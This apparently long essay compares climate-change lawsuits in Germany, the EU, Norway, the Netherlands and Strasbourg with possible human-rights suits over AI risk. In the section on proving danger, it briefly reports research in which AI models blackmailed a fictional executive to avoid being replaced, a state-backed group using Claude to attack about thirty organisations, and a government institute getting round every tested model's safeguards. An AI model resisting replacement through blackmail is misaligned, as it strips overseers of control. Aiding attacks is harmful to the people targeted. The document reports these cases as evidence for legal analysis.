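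This is closer to the common story, because some of the people who lost came back with a different claim and succeeded. But the new statute probably helped them more than their earlier defeat did. It gave the judges a binding text to review, and the claimants could challenge it without going through the lower courts. They won on how the statute spread the burden over time, but lost again on the argument closest to the one that had failed in Berlin, that Germany was already breaching its duty to protect them. The Constitutional Court decided other complaints at the same time, including one from 2018, before the Berlin ruling, so the question would have reached the Court even if the farmers had never sued.

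Verheyen was also one of the lawyers in *Carvalho*. In May 2018 ten families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji, together with an association of young Sámi in Sweden, asked the EU's courts to annul the legislation behind the Union's 2030 target of cutting emissions by at least 40%. They wanted a cut of 50% to 60%. Under a 1963 Court of Justice test, private claimants can challenge this kind of legislation only if it concerns them individually. It must affect them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. The families argued that climate change harms each person in a different way. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2019 because it would let almost anyone sue, and the Court of Justice agreed on 25 March 2021.

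The German judges had dated their decision one day earlier. The two cases shared a lawyer, much of the same science and a claimant, Lüke Recktenwald, whose family runs a hotel on the North Sea island of Langeoog. The clearest difference between the cases was who could get into court. The EU later raised its target to 55%, within the range the families had asked for, but through ordinary legislation. The 1963 test still stands, and it would also block most private claimants who wanted to directly challenge EU AI legislation as too weak.

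### Norway: a lost right and a useful sentence

Norway's government awarded ten licences in 2016 to look for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic and a youth group, Nature and Youth, sued under Article 112 of the Norwegian constitution, which protects the right to a healthy environment. They lost in the Oslo District Court, in the court of appeal and, in December 2020, before the full Supreme Court. The judges held that a court may set aside a decision of parliament under Article 112 only if parliament has grossly disregarded its duties. By eleven votes to four, they also rejected the complaint that the government should have assessed the emissions from burning the oil before it opened the area. The majority thought the government could do that later, when a company applied to begin production.

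The loss on the constitutional claim still stands, and every later Norwegian claimant must meet the high threshold for Article 112. The campaigners complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, and the court found no violation in October 2025.

The majority's remark about the later stage proved more useful to the claimants. In 2023 the same two groups sued over three North Sea fields where the government had approved production without assessing the emissions from burning the oil and gas. The Oslo District Court ruled for them in January 2024. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), the London School of Economics' annual survey, reports that Norway's Supreme Court then supported their position in an interim ruling and that the court of appeal confirmed it in its final judgment. The court of the European Free Trade Association also helped their case by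 interpreting the EU rules on impact assessment as requiring that these emissions be counted.

This is the clearest case discussed here of a defeat leading to a victory. The victory was much smaller than the original aim, because a government may still approve the field after assessing the emissions. It was possible only because the judges who ruled against the claimants had described something the government still had to do. An AI claimant could benefit in the same way if a court dismissed a challenge on the ground that a regulator would examine the system before release, and the regulator then failed to do so.

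### What changed between the loss and the next ruling

The table compares these four sequences with an American one. In 2011 supporters of Our Children's Trust, the law firm behind *Juliana*, asked the Montana Supreme Court to declare that the state held the atmosphere in trust for its citizens. The court refused to take the case directly because it depended on disputed facts that a trial judge should resolve.

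| Place and years | Later result | Argument | Court | Law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2019 to 2020 | Won on statute, lost on rights | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| Germany, 2019 to 2021 | Won in part | Burden on future freedom added | Constitutional, in place of administrative | New climate statute | New estimate of the national carbon budget |
| EU, 2019 to 2021 | Lost again | Same | Higher | Same | Court never weighed it |
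| Norway, 2020 to 2024 | Won | Narrowed to a missing assessment | Trial court, in a new case | Same duty to assess, later stage of approval | Little in dispute |
| Montana, 2011 to 2024 | Won | Aimed at one state law | Trial court first | Same constitution | Full trial with experts |

Claimants in Norway and Montana plainly learned from earlier losses. In both places, judges had rejected the earlier claim for a reason that a better-designed case could address. The young people in *Held v. Montana* began in a trial court, put on a full case and attacked a specific law, which barred officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. Finnish campaigners have made partial progress of this kind. According to UNEP, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court dismissed their first case because a claimant could not appeal against mere inaction. It dismissed the next as premature, but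 left open a challenge if the state went on to miss its targets. The court's objection has narrowed, though the campaigners have yet to win anything.

Learning from the early losses does not fully explain the later wins. In Ireland, the claimants won after repeating their arguments, while in *Lighthiser* the redesigned claim has so far failed.

Claimants sometimes have to lose before they can reach a higher court. If they win in the first court, they have nothing to appeal, and they must normally lose at home before going to the European Court of Human Rights, as the Swiss women in *KlimaSeniorinnen* did. A defeat at home is then useful whatever the national judges say, provided the claimants put the substance of their complaint to them. But appeals are risky for both sides. In Belgium, an appeal court gave claimants the binding target that the first judge had refused them, an emissions cut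 of at least 55% by 2030. The Australian teenagers in *Sharma* won at trial but lost every important point on appeal.

Much of what changed came from outside the courts. The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave claimants a temperature goal that governments had accepted, and UNEP dates the surge in new cases from that year. National parliaments also passed climate statutes. Claimants in Ireland won by relying on one, and claimants in Germany challenged another. Scientists improved their methods for linking emissions to particular harms, and Setzer and Higham find that courts now see better-constructed chains of causation as a result. The claimants who lost in 2011 or 2012 brought about none of this, so the claimants of 2020 would have had almost the same material if those earlier cases had never been filed.

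This seems the strongest of the explanations and the least comforting for anyone planning an early AI suit. Losing the first case would not help produce an AI equivalent of the Paris goal. If such a standard arrived anyway, later claimants could use it whether or not anyone had lost before them, but an earlier loss might leave them with an adverse precedent to overcome.

### What the counts show

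People may also remember the wins and forget how many suits were filed. Setzer and Higham count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries by the end of 2025, including 249 new ones that year. Most are unlike the claims discussed here. The closest are what they call government framework cases, which challenge the ambition or implementation of a state's climate policy as a whole. They know of at least 163 such cases filed between 2015 and 2025.

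At least 49 of these cases have reached a country's highest court. The result was favourable to climate action in 18 and unfavourable in 31, a success rate of about 37%. Among all suits against governments, including challenges to a single mine or road, 215 reached a highest court, and more than half of those ended favourably. The lower rate is the more relevant one for an AI claimant challenging a state's entire approach to frontier AI.

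Chance alone could produce some early losses followed by later wins. As a rough calculation, suppose every framework case that reached a top court had the same 37% chance of success, regardless of how earlier cases went. A country with two such cases would have about a 23% chance of a loss followed by a win (0.63 × 0.37), and the same chance of a win followed by a loss. Across a few dozen countries, we would therefore expect to see a few losses followed by wins.

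If defeats taught claimants how to win, losses followed by wins should clearly outnumber wins followed by losses. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, and the known cases don't strongly support either answer. Ireland has had both sequences. Many climate cases have reached Germany's highest courts, and Setzer and Higham describe the success rate there as relatively low despite the fame of *Neubauer*. In the American states, claimants won *Held* and reached a settlement in Hawaii, but constitutional claims failed in Utah, New Mexico, Virginia and Alaska. UNEP lists those failed claims as decided since its 2023 report.

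UNEP gives no totals for wins and losses and calls the outcomes of these broad suits "mixed". Its data come from a Columbia University database that sometimes adds a case only after a court has decided it, so suits that claimants dropped may be missing. According to the methodological annexes to the London survey, *Global trends in climate change litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), a top court's refusal to hear a case counts as an outcome, and a case can switch between favourable and unfavourable as appeals proceed. Success rates also vary widely by region, so a worldwide percentage is a poor forecast for any particular country. Courts in South and Southeast Asia, where constitutions often protect the environment, favour claimants far more than North American courts do.

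According to the annexes, an unfavourable result can still help. Their example is *Sacchi v. Argentina*, a complaint by children from several countries that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child dismissed in 2021 because they had not first tried their national courts. The Committee nevertheless accepted that a state can be responsible for the effects of its emissions on children abroad. Later claimants could cite that finding, but the European Court of Human Rights refused in 2024 to extend states' responsibility across borders in that way.

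### Choosing a case, and using a defeat

In OpenGlobalRights' *Thinking strategically about climate litigation*, Ben Batros and Tessa Khan, two lawyers with long experience of human rights and climate cases, summarise practical lessons from the older human rights movement. They see a case as one tool within a larger plan. Before filing, they say, lawyers should be able to state the change they want, how the case contributes to it and why a lawsuit is the best means. The case may contribute through something other than the judgment, such as documents the other side has to disclose or an official position the government has to take in public.

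They warn that the wrong case, the wrong time, the wrong court or an overambitious claim can each set a cause back. A defeat may give legal approval to the conduct being challenged, put more cautious claims at risk and damage the credibility of the evidence. To avoid this, they propose thinking hard beforehand about how the judges and the opponent will react.

Starting with the most prominent target can set a bad precedent, as it did in Australia. Lawyers tried to bring a private prosecution against Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's foreign minister, for crimes against humanity. The High Court of Australia ruled in 2019 that private citizens could not bring such prosecutions. The ruling came before anyone had brought one against a lesser-known defendant, whose case might have shown the judges how these prosecutions could work. The choice of court can do similar damage. The European Court of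 Human Rights upheld France's ban on full-face veils in 2014, and that ruling weakened the effect of a UN committee's later decision against the ban.

Batros and Khan think ambitious cases with uncertain prospects can be worth bringing if the lawyers have weighed the risk against the expected value. They also point out that urgency is a reason for caution as well as speed, because repeating old mistakes would waste the little time a movement has. If the plan depends on a judgment, urgency is a weak reason to sue, because claimants have little control over when the last appeal ends, and *Juliana* took almost ten years.

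In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), the best-known case for the value of losing, the American law professor Douglas NeJaime argued that a skilful movement can turn a defeat to its advantage. A loss can give an organisation a clearer identity and bring in angry supporters and donors. Advocates can also take the same demand to legislators, officials or other courts, and tell the public that the judges have failed to protect people. The campaign for gay rights in the United States is an obvious example. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) that states could criminalise gay sex, advocates got such laws repealed or struck down in individual states, and the Court overruled *Bowers* in 2003.

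These benefits depend on what a movement does with the loss, and almost all of them are political. They don't make the precedent any less harmful. *Bowers* remained the law for seventeen years, and other courts relied on it against gay claimants throughout. The argument also assumes that the movement has members to rally and that other institutions are willing to listen. Groups worried about AI catastrophe might have both in some countries, but a sympathetic parliament would be a reason to lobby before going to court.

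Kim Bouwer, a specialist in climate litigation, argued in *The Unsexy Future of Climate Change Litigation* (2018) that lawyers and scholars concentrate on a few spectacular suits and overlook the ordinary disputes about planning, property or negligence in which judges deal with climate change every day. She later criticised the idea of a "holy grail" case that would transform the field by itself. Setzer and Higham, whose own survey concentrates on strategic cases, accept that focusing too much on them misses how climate change interacts with the rest of the law.

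Routine cases carry less risk of setting a bad precedent because a judge can decide them without ruling on large questions, as in the Australian planning case against MACH Energy. Campaigning motives can even count against a claimant, and may have done so in *ClientEarth v. Shell*, a British suit against an oil company's directors, according to the annexes by Setzer and Higham. The AI equivalent might be a dispute over whether a regulator followed its own procedure or withheld a safety report it had to publish. Such a case would attract less attention than a claim about extinction, and losing it would do much less harm to later claimants.

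### How much did anyone plan?

The word "strategic" suggests that campaigners tested weak arguments first and saved their best for later. There is some evidence that they coordinated. Friends of the Irish Environment took inspiration from *Urgenda*, Verheyen worked on several of the European suits, and Our Children's Trust supported legal actions across the American states in 2011. Setzer and Higham describe an emerging international network that gives litigants ideas and money.

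These people mostly worked in parallel, however. *Carvalho*, the Berlin farmers' case and the earliest of the German constitutional complaints all began in 2018, before the lawyers in any of them could learn from the others' results. Trying several arguments at once is reasonable when nobody knows which will work, provided that losing one case does not harm the others. The Berlin and Luxembourg cases met that condition, because an adverse ruling on access to the EU's courts did not bind the German Constitutional Court.

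There was even less of a sequence at the international level. Setzer and Higham describe national, regional and international rulings as a cycle in which each encourages the next, but they caution that it is "not necessarily one of sequence or causation". Vulnerable states, unhappy with the pace of climate negotiations, drove the requests for advisory opinions, and the opinions hardly mention national climate judgments. International courts have influenced national courts more than the reverse, but national judges seem to have cited the opinions mainly to reinforce conclusions they had already reached on other grounds.

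Some of the results were accidental. A Pakistani case about urban planning began in 1995 without any argument about climate change, but the Supreme Court's 2022 judgment in the case included significant reasoning on the subject, according to the annexes.

Supporters of AI litigation could coordinate better than this, since they are few and no court has yet ruled on a state's duty. They could agree to start with narrow claims in separate legal systems and hold back the broad ones. But they could not stop people outside the agreement from suing. The Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI did not need anyone's permission, and neither would someone suing a government.

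## Evidence: what persuaded the Dutch courts and what AI claimants could show

Two rulings of the Hague District Court show how much depends on what claimants choose to prove. In 2015 the court ordered the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. In February 2026 it refused to order stricter rules on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The PFAS claimants had standing, and the judges accepted that Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights were relevant to their claim. They lost because they could not show that the government was doing less than the law required.

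### *Urgenda*: a number that governments had already accepted

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the state in 2013. About 900 citizens joined it, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation. Urgenda wanted Dutch emissions to be 40%, or at least 25%, below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government was relying on a 20% target for the European Union as a whole.

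In June 2015 the District Court ordered an emissions cut of at least 25%. It held that Urgenda, as a foundation, could not be a victim under the Convention, so it relied on the Dutch law of negligence. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018 but based it on Articles 2 and 8. Dutch law lets an interest group sue on behalf of residents, and those residents can rely on the Convention. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed and made the order final.

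Both sides accepted the science of climate change, so no judge had to resolve a disagreement between experts about whether it was dangerous. The state acknowledged that emissions threatened lives in the Netherlands and that it had to help reduce them. It disputed only whether human rights law required this and how fast it had to act.

The 25% figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel. Its 2007 assessment included a scenario for limiting greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to 450 parts per million by 2100, which offered a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. In that scenario, developed countries as a group cut their emissions to 25% to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. Governments endorsed the need for deep cuts at the Bali climate conference later that year. In Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol cited the range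 and urged developed countries to raise their targets to match it. Later conferences repeated the call.

The state pointed out that none of these decisions was legally binding. The Supreme Court agreed but applied the "common ground" method, which the European Court of Human Rights uses to interpret the Convention. Under this method, judges take account of standards that states widely share, even if the state before them never formally accepted those standards. If governments and scientists broadly agree on how to divide the work of preventing a danger, a court can work out the least that one state must do. The Supreme Court limited this to "clear-cut cases".

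The state had three arguments against using the range:

- The range applied to developed countries as a group. The judges replied that each country is responsible for its own share, and that the state had not explained why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than the average.
- The IPCC's next assessment, in 2013 and 2014, had replaced the range. The judges found that it contained no targets for 2020, and that many of its new scenarios assumed technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air that did not exist on a sufficient scale.
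- The Netherlands could cut less now and catch up after 2020. The judges observed that delay makes later cuts larger, costlier and riskier, and that the state had not said what it would do to catch up.

The state's own record was at least as damaging. Until 2011 the Dutch target for 2020 was a 30% cut. In 2009 a minister had written to parliament that cuts of 25% to 40% were necessary to stay on a credible path to the 2°C limit. The government then lowered the target without giving a scientific reason. When the appeal judges asked what the 2020 target would be if the straight line behind the state's later targets were extended back to that year, the state answered 28%.

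Once Urgenda had shown that governments, including the Dutch one, considered emissions cuts of at least 25% necessary, the state had to justify doing less. It said only that there "are certainly possibilities" for faster cuts later.

### Why the order stopped at 25%

Urgenda had asked for 40%, and by 2019 the science supported deeper cuts than in 2007, because governments had adopted 1.5°C as the safer limit. The judges still chose 25%, the lowest number in the range. The District Court thought ordering more would intrude on the government's discretion, and the Supreme Court called 25% an absolute minimum. Anyone who accepted the range had to accept a cut of at least 25%, but choosing a higher figure within it would have been a political decision.

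The judges also let the government choose how to comply, whether by closing coal plants, taxing fuel or doing something else. Dutch courts may not order parliament to pass a law with particular content, but they may order the state to achieve a result.

When the Court of Appeal ruled, the expected cut in emissions was 23%, two percentage points short of the 25% standard, with a margin of uncertainty from 19% to 27%. The government might have reached 25% without any order, but the judges considered the danger too serious to leave that to chance. Because the standard was precise, a small and uncertain shortfall was enough for the claimants to win.

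### PFAS: the same rights, a different result

Manufacturers use PFAS in many products, including non-stick pans, food packaging and firefighting foam. They are called "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly, and some cause cancer. Eleven organisations summoned the Dutch state over PFAS in April 2024, according to *Uittreksel van de dagvaarding* (2024), a summary by the claimants' law firm, Knoops' advocaten. *Environmental groups take Dutch state to court over PFAS* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) reported that five groups were still pursuing the case at the hearing in December 2025.

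The claimants asked the court to order the state to halt or minimise all PFAS emissions and to make scientific guideline values legally binding. They also sought a declaration that the state would unlawfully miss a European deadline of December 2027 for PFOS, a type of PFAS, in surface water. On 11 February 2026 the court dismissed all their claims.

*Dutch Court dismisses PFAS claim against Dutch State* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the judges granted the claimants standing by analogy with *Urgenda* and *KlimaSeniorinnen*, and accepted that Articles 2 and 8 help define the state's duty of care over PFAS. But the judges also took from *Urgenda* the principle that government and parliament have broad discretion, and that a court may check only whether they have stayed within the law.

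The test that followed was hard to meet. According to *PFAS* (de Jager, 2026), an article in a Dutch journal of agricultural law, a court can intervene only if the legal framework cannot provide effective protection or the state is plainly failing in its duty. The state was seeking a Europe-wide restriction, promoting alternatives, limiting emissions through permits, and spending €500 million on clean-up. The court found this policy adequate "in light of the current state of knowledge".

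Permits were especially important. All PFAS now count as substances of very high concern under Dutch law, so companies must minimise their emissions, and authorities can tighten existing permits. The claimants argued that the rules needed specific limits for PFAS. The judges thought limits might make the rules clearer, but found that authorities could already enforce the existing rules. According to Taylor Wessing's *Challenging the State's PFAS policy* (2026), the judges wanted concrete evidence that permits and enforcement were inadequate. The claimants pointed out that the state could ban discharges, but this did not satisfy the judges because they offered no research or legal analysis to support a ban.

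Unlike many claimants, these groups could cite numbers, because the European Food Safety Authority and the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, have both published guideline values for PFAS. RIVM's research suggests that almost everyone in the Netherlands has too much PFAS in their blood, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch government is doing its job on PFAS control, court rules* (2026). But the guideline values only indicate how much exposure is safe. They do not determine how quickly or by what means a government must reduce it, whereas the range in *Urgenda* set out what governments had to do and by when.

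The PFOS standard came closer, because it had a legal source and a deadline. But European law allows for postponement, so the judges could not be sure that the state would breach the standard. Claimants who sued after the final deadline had passed would have avoided that objection.

The state also had its own experts. The responsible ministry asked RIVM to check the factual claims in the summons to help with its defence. *RIVM feitencheck Dagvaarding* (van der Aa, Bil and colleagues, 2025) names fifteen specialists. A government institute can help the government answer claimants even when its findings help them prove a danger.

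Freshfields understood in June 2026 that the claimants had appealed. Even if the appeal fails, this will be one of the less damaging defeats for later claimants, because the judges accepted that the state has a duty.

The same court was much stricter with the state two weeks earlier, in the case about climate change on the Caribbean island of Bonaire. The state lost partly because its climate policy fell short of internationally agreed minimum standards, according to Houthoff's *Rechtbank verplicht Staat tot scherpere emissiedoelen en klimaatadaptatieplan voor Bonaire*. For example, the government had not calculated how much the country would still emit before reaching climate neutrality, according to a government summary in Officiële bekendmakingen. The European Court had listed that calculation among a state's duties in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. On 24 November 2026 the appeal court refused to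 suspend most of the Bonaire order but exempted aviation and shipping, Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reported.

Living close to an obvious source of pollution does not guarantee success either. In July 2026 the Hague court found in summary proceedings that the state was meeting its obligations to people who live near the Tata Steel works, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter* (2026).

A private defendant has less protection. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court ruled for a business against its neighbour, which made fire-extinguishing powder containing PFAS. De Jager explains that the judges considered the risk to employees sufficiently plausible, even though there was no health limit for PFAS in air. They could order the neighbour to obey its permit and the environmental rules without judging national policy.

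### What an AI claimant would have to prove

Together, the two cases suggest that an AI claimant would need to prove five things. The European Court of Human Rights may also require separate proof of harm to a particular person.

| What to prove | *Urgenda* | PFAS |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | The state admitted it | Dutch law already recognised it |
| Broad expert agreement | IPCC reports that governments endorsed | Agreement that exposure was too high |
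| The state's knowledge | Its own letters and targets | Grew over time, and the state acted on it |
| A yardstick | A cut of at least 25% by 2020 | Exposure limits, and a water standard with a movable deadline |
| A shortfall | An expected cut of 23% | Claimants did not show that existing powers were inadequate |

### The danger

*Urgenda* gives AI claimants some help in showing that a risk is immediate. The Supreme Court read "immediate" to mean that a risk directly threatens the people concerned, even if it may not materialise for decades. It added that a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of harm obliges a state to act. But the judges wrote this about a danger the state had admitted. In an AI case the government would probably call experts to dispute the danger, and the evidence is much stronger for some dangers than for others.

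The best-documented danger to life is that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training do this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

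A government would answer that good advice does not necessarily produce a working weapon. It could cite *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI assistance completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference well within chance. The trial gives a judge a reason to doubt that test scores translate directly into danger. It does not settle the question, because the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and developers have since released much more capable models.

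AI-assisted cyberattacks are easier to prove because they have happened. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The groups suing five AI companies in California also cite incidents like this, which show that safeguards can fail outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence of a threat to life, since the attackers were after information.

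Loss of control is the hardest danger to prove. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave models from several developers control of email accounts at simulated companies. Some models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The experiment shows that such behaviour can occur, but the researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, said in February that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not enough to escape human control. Because models are improving so quickly, both the claimant and the government would need fresh evidence at trial.

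Claimants can also quote the developers. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement is useful because the signatories' companies profit from the technology. But it does not explain how the danger would arise, and a sceptical judge could suspect that companies gain from making their products sound powerful.

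Securities filings need similar care. Alphabet and Microsoft both warn investors in their annual reports that AI could cause harm, mostly by describing lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Lawyers draft these warnings broadly so that shareholders cannot later claim the company hid a risk. A general warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely the harm is. A specific factual admission, such as a statement that a model had crossed one of the company's own safety thresholds, would be much stronger.

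### Expert agreement

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than a hundred independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty countries and international organisations.

The International AI Safety Report differs from the IPCC's assessments in two ways that a court would notice. First, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the summaries hard to disown later, whereas Bengio and the other writers had the final say over the AI report. Second, the writers avoid recommending particular policies. The IPCC's 2007 assessment included a scenario in which developed countries cut emissions by a stated amount, and there is no comparable figure for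 AI.

Bengio and colleagues record disagreement about the most serious danger, loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, others think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. Grace and colleagues found a similar spread in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question.

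Claimants would argue that few engineers would accept a 5% chance of disaster in a bridge or an aircraft. The government would reply that the respondents were guessing, since nobody has a tested method for calculating this probability. Both points are fair. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but it does not reliably measure how large the danger is.

The government could also call experts who reject the premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and good system design. They think drastic measures against speculative dangers could make society less resilient. But they still support many kinds of safety work, so claimants could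 ask for measures that both camps favour.

A claimant would not need experts to agree about extinction if most of them accepted a narrower claim that supports the order sought. One candidate is that developers cannot yet reliably stop determined users from misusing their models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although one of the newer models took its testers far longer. The UK government would have difficulty disputing its own institute's findings.

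### What the government knew

A government's knowledge of the risk is probably the easiest part of the case to prove. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed, so none of them could plausibly claim that it had not been warned. Several of the signatories then set up institutes to test models.

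The PFAS ruling shows why this would not be enough. The claimants in that case alleged that the state had long known about the harm. The judges answered that knowledge had developed gradually, that the state had acted on it, and that early awareness did not automatically create an earlier duty to do more. Warnings about AI are also more general than the experts' report on the rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız*.

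*Urgenda* suggests that claimants look for a measure the government once thought necessary and later abandoned without explanation. In the United States, for example, President Biden issued an order in October 2023 requiring developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the United Kingdom, the government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

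The comparison is imperfect because the Dutch minister had explained which emissions cuts were necessary and why, and the state still accepted that science in court. A promise to legislate shows only that ministers once thought a law desirable, and a new government can say that it weighs the risks differently. A case would be much closer to *Urgenda* if a technical assessment had found a particular safeguard necessary and the government had then dropped it to save money or time.

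### Looking for a yardstick

Nobody has produced a number for AI equivalent to the 25% cut. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but it produced no shared thresholds. Claimants could have used the common-ground method to bring agreed thresholds into a human rights case.

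*Company thresholds.* At the same meeting, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Several have since published thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. These are specific, and a company that has adopted one cannot easily call it unworkable. But each company writes its own and can change it. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The thresholds also describe only what the company will do, so a judge would need a further reason to hold a government responsible when a company ignores them.

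*The EU code of practice.* The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. It names four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

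The code comes closest to a shared standard, because it has official backing and specialists helped to write it, but its requirements are mostly procedural. A developer must decide in advance which level of risk it will accept and explain why, but the code does not set that level. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, but this threshold determines only which models the rules cover, not how safe they must be. The Commission, rather than the member states, enforces these duties, so a national government could say that it was not responsible for any failure.

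*Statutory duties.* California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition identifies the subject of the law but does not set a standard. A claimant could make more use of the state's own duty, which from 2027 requires the office to publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it. A court could easily tell whether the office had done so, but ordering it to publish a summary would reduce the danger very little.

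*Limits from other fields.* A claimant could also compare AI risk with the limits used in ordinary safety law. Dutch flood policy aims to keep each resident's risk of dying in a flood to no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. A 5% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, some fifty times the flood limit. A judge would be unlikely to rely on this comparison, although it makes the stakes vivid. Engineers estimate flood risk from water levels and the strength of dykes, whereas the 5% is the middle of a wide range of personal opinions.

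The procedural standards therefore look the most usable for now. They fit the Supreme Court's statement in *Urgenda* that a state must act with due diligence and be able to justify its policy. A court could ask whether a government had assessed a named danger, consulted its own experts and explained why it considered its measures sufficient. A claimant who won on that basis might get only a better explanation of the same policy.

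### The shortfall

A court can judge a government against a procedural standard, but the PFAS case illustrates that the claimant must also show why the government's existing powers are inadequate. Naming a stricter measure that the government could have taken is not enough.

This might be easier with AI than with PFAS, at least in some countries. The Dutch state won largely because regulators could already tighten permits. A government with no legal power to require tests before a model's release, or to block the release of a dangerous one, could not make the same argument. The AI Security Institute, for instance, was set up without such powers and has depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. A claimant could argue that a voluntary arrangement leaves the public unprotected whenever a developer refuses, and could cite examples of late, partial or missing access.

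The argument is weaker inside the EU because of the AI Act. A government there would describe the Act much as the Dutch state described its permit system, as a framework that authorities can use and strengthen. The claimant would then need evidence of how the Act works in practice, such as serious incidents that nobody investigated or risk assessments that the authorities never examined.

Companies and governments hold much of that evidence. Developers choose which test results to publish, and testing institutes often agree to keep details confidential. Urgenda could build its case almost entirely from public reports and the state's own letters, but an AI claimant might first have to use freedom of information requests, or a smaller lawsuit over access to documents, to find out whether a shortfall exists.

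## The European Court of Human Rights: what climate claimants won and lost

A claimant with good evidence can still lose if the court finds the claim inadmissible. On 9 April 2024, the same seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on three climate cases that relied on much the same science. Only one applicant won, a Swiss association of older women called Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz. The other applicants were four women who had applied alongside the association, a French politician, and six young people from Portugal. The judges found their claims inadmissible without deciding whether governments had done enough for them.

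### The Swiss case: three refusals at home

The association had more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73. It and the individual women asked the Swiss federal authorities to cut emissions from their 1990 level by at least 25% by 2020 and 50% by 2030, and to start preparing the necessary laws. They also asked the authorities to enforce the 20% cut that Swiss law already required. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the environment ministry refused in April 2017 because the women wanted general rules to reduce emissions worldwide, which did not concern their own legal position.

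The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal in November 2018. It reasoned that warming harms many groups in different ways, from small children in heatwaves to farmers and ski resorts, so women over 75 had no closer connection to the matter than the general public.

In May 2020 the Federal Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal, mainly because it thought there was still time. It expected warming to reach 1.5°C around 2040, and the Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2°C" later still. It concluded that the women's rights were not yet affected seriously enough, and suggested that the women pursue their aims through politics.

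The Swiss claimants only partly overcame these objections at Strasbourg. Jusletter's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* records that the judges found a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention by sixteen votes to one. They also unanimously found a breach of Article 6, which guarantees access to a court.

### Why only the association could complain

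The Court's earlier environmental cases usually concerned a known source of harm, such as a factory or a rubbish tip, and people who lived near it. Greenhouse gases come from ordinary activities everywhere and hurt people through a long chain of events. The judges therefore devised new tests for climate change rather than apply the earlier cases directly.

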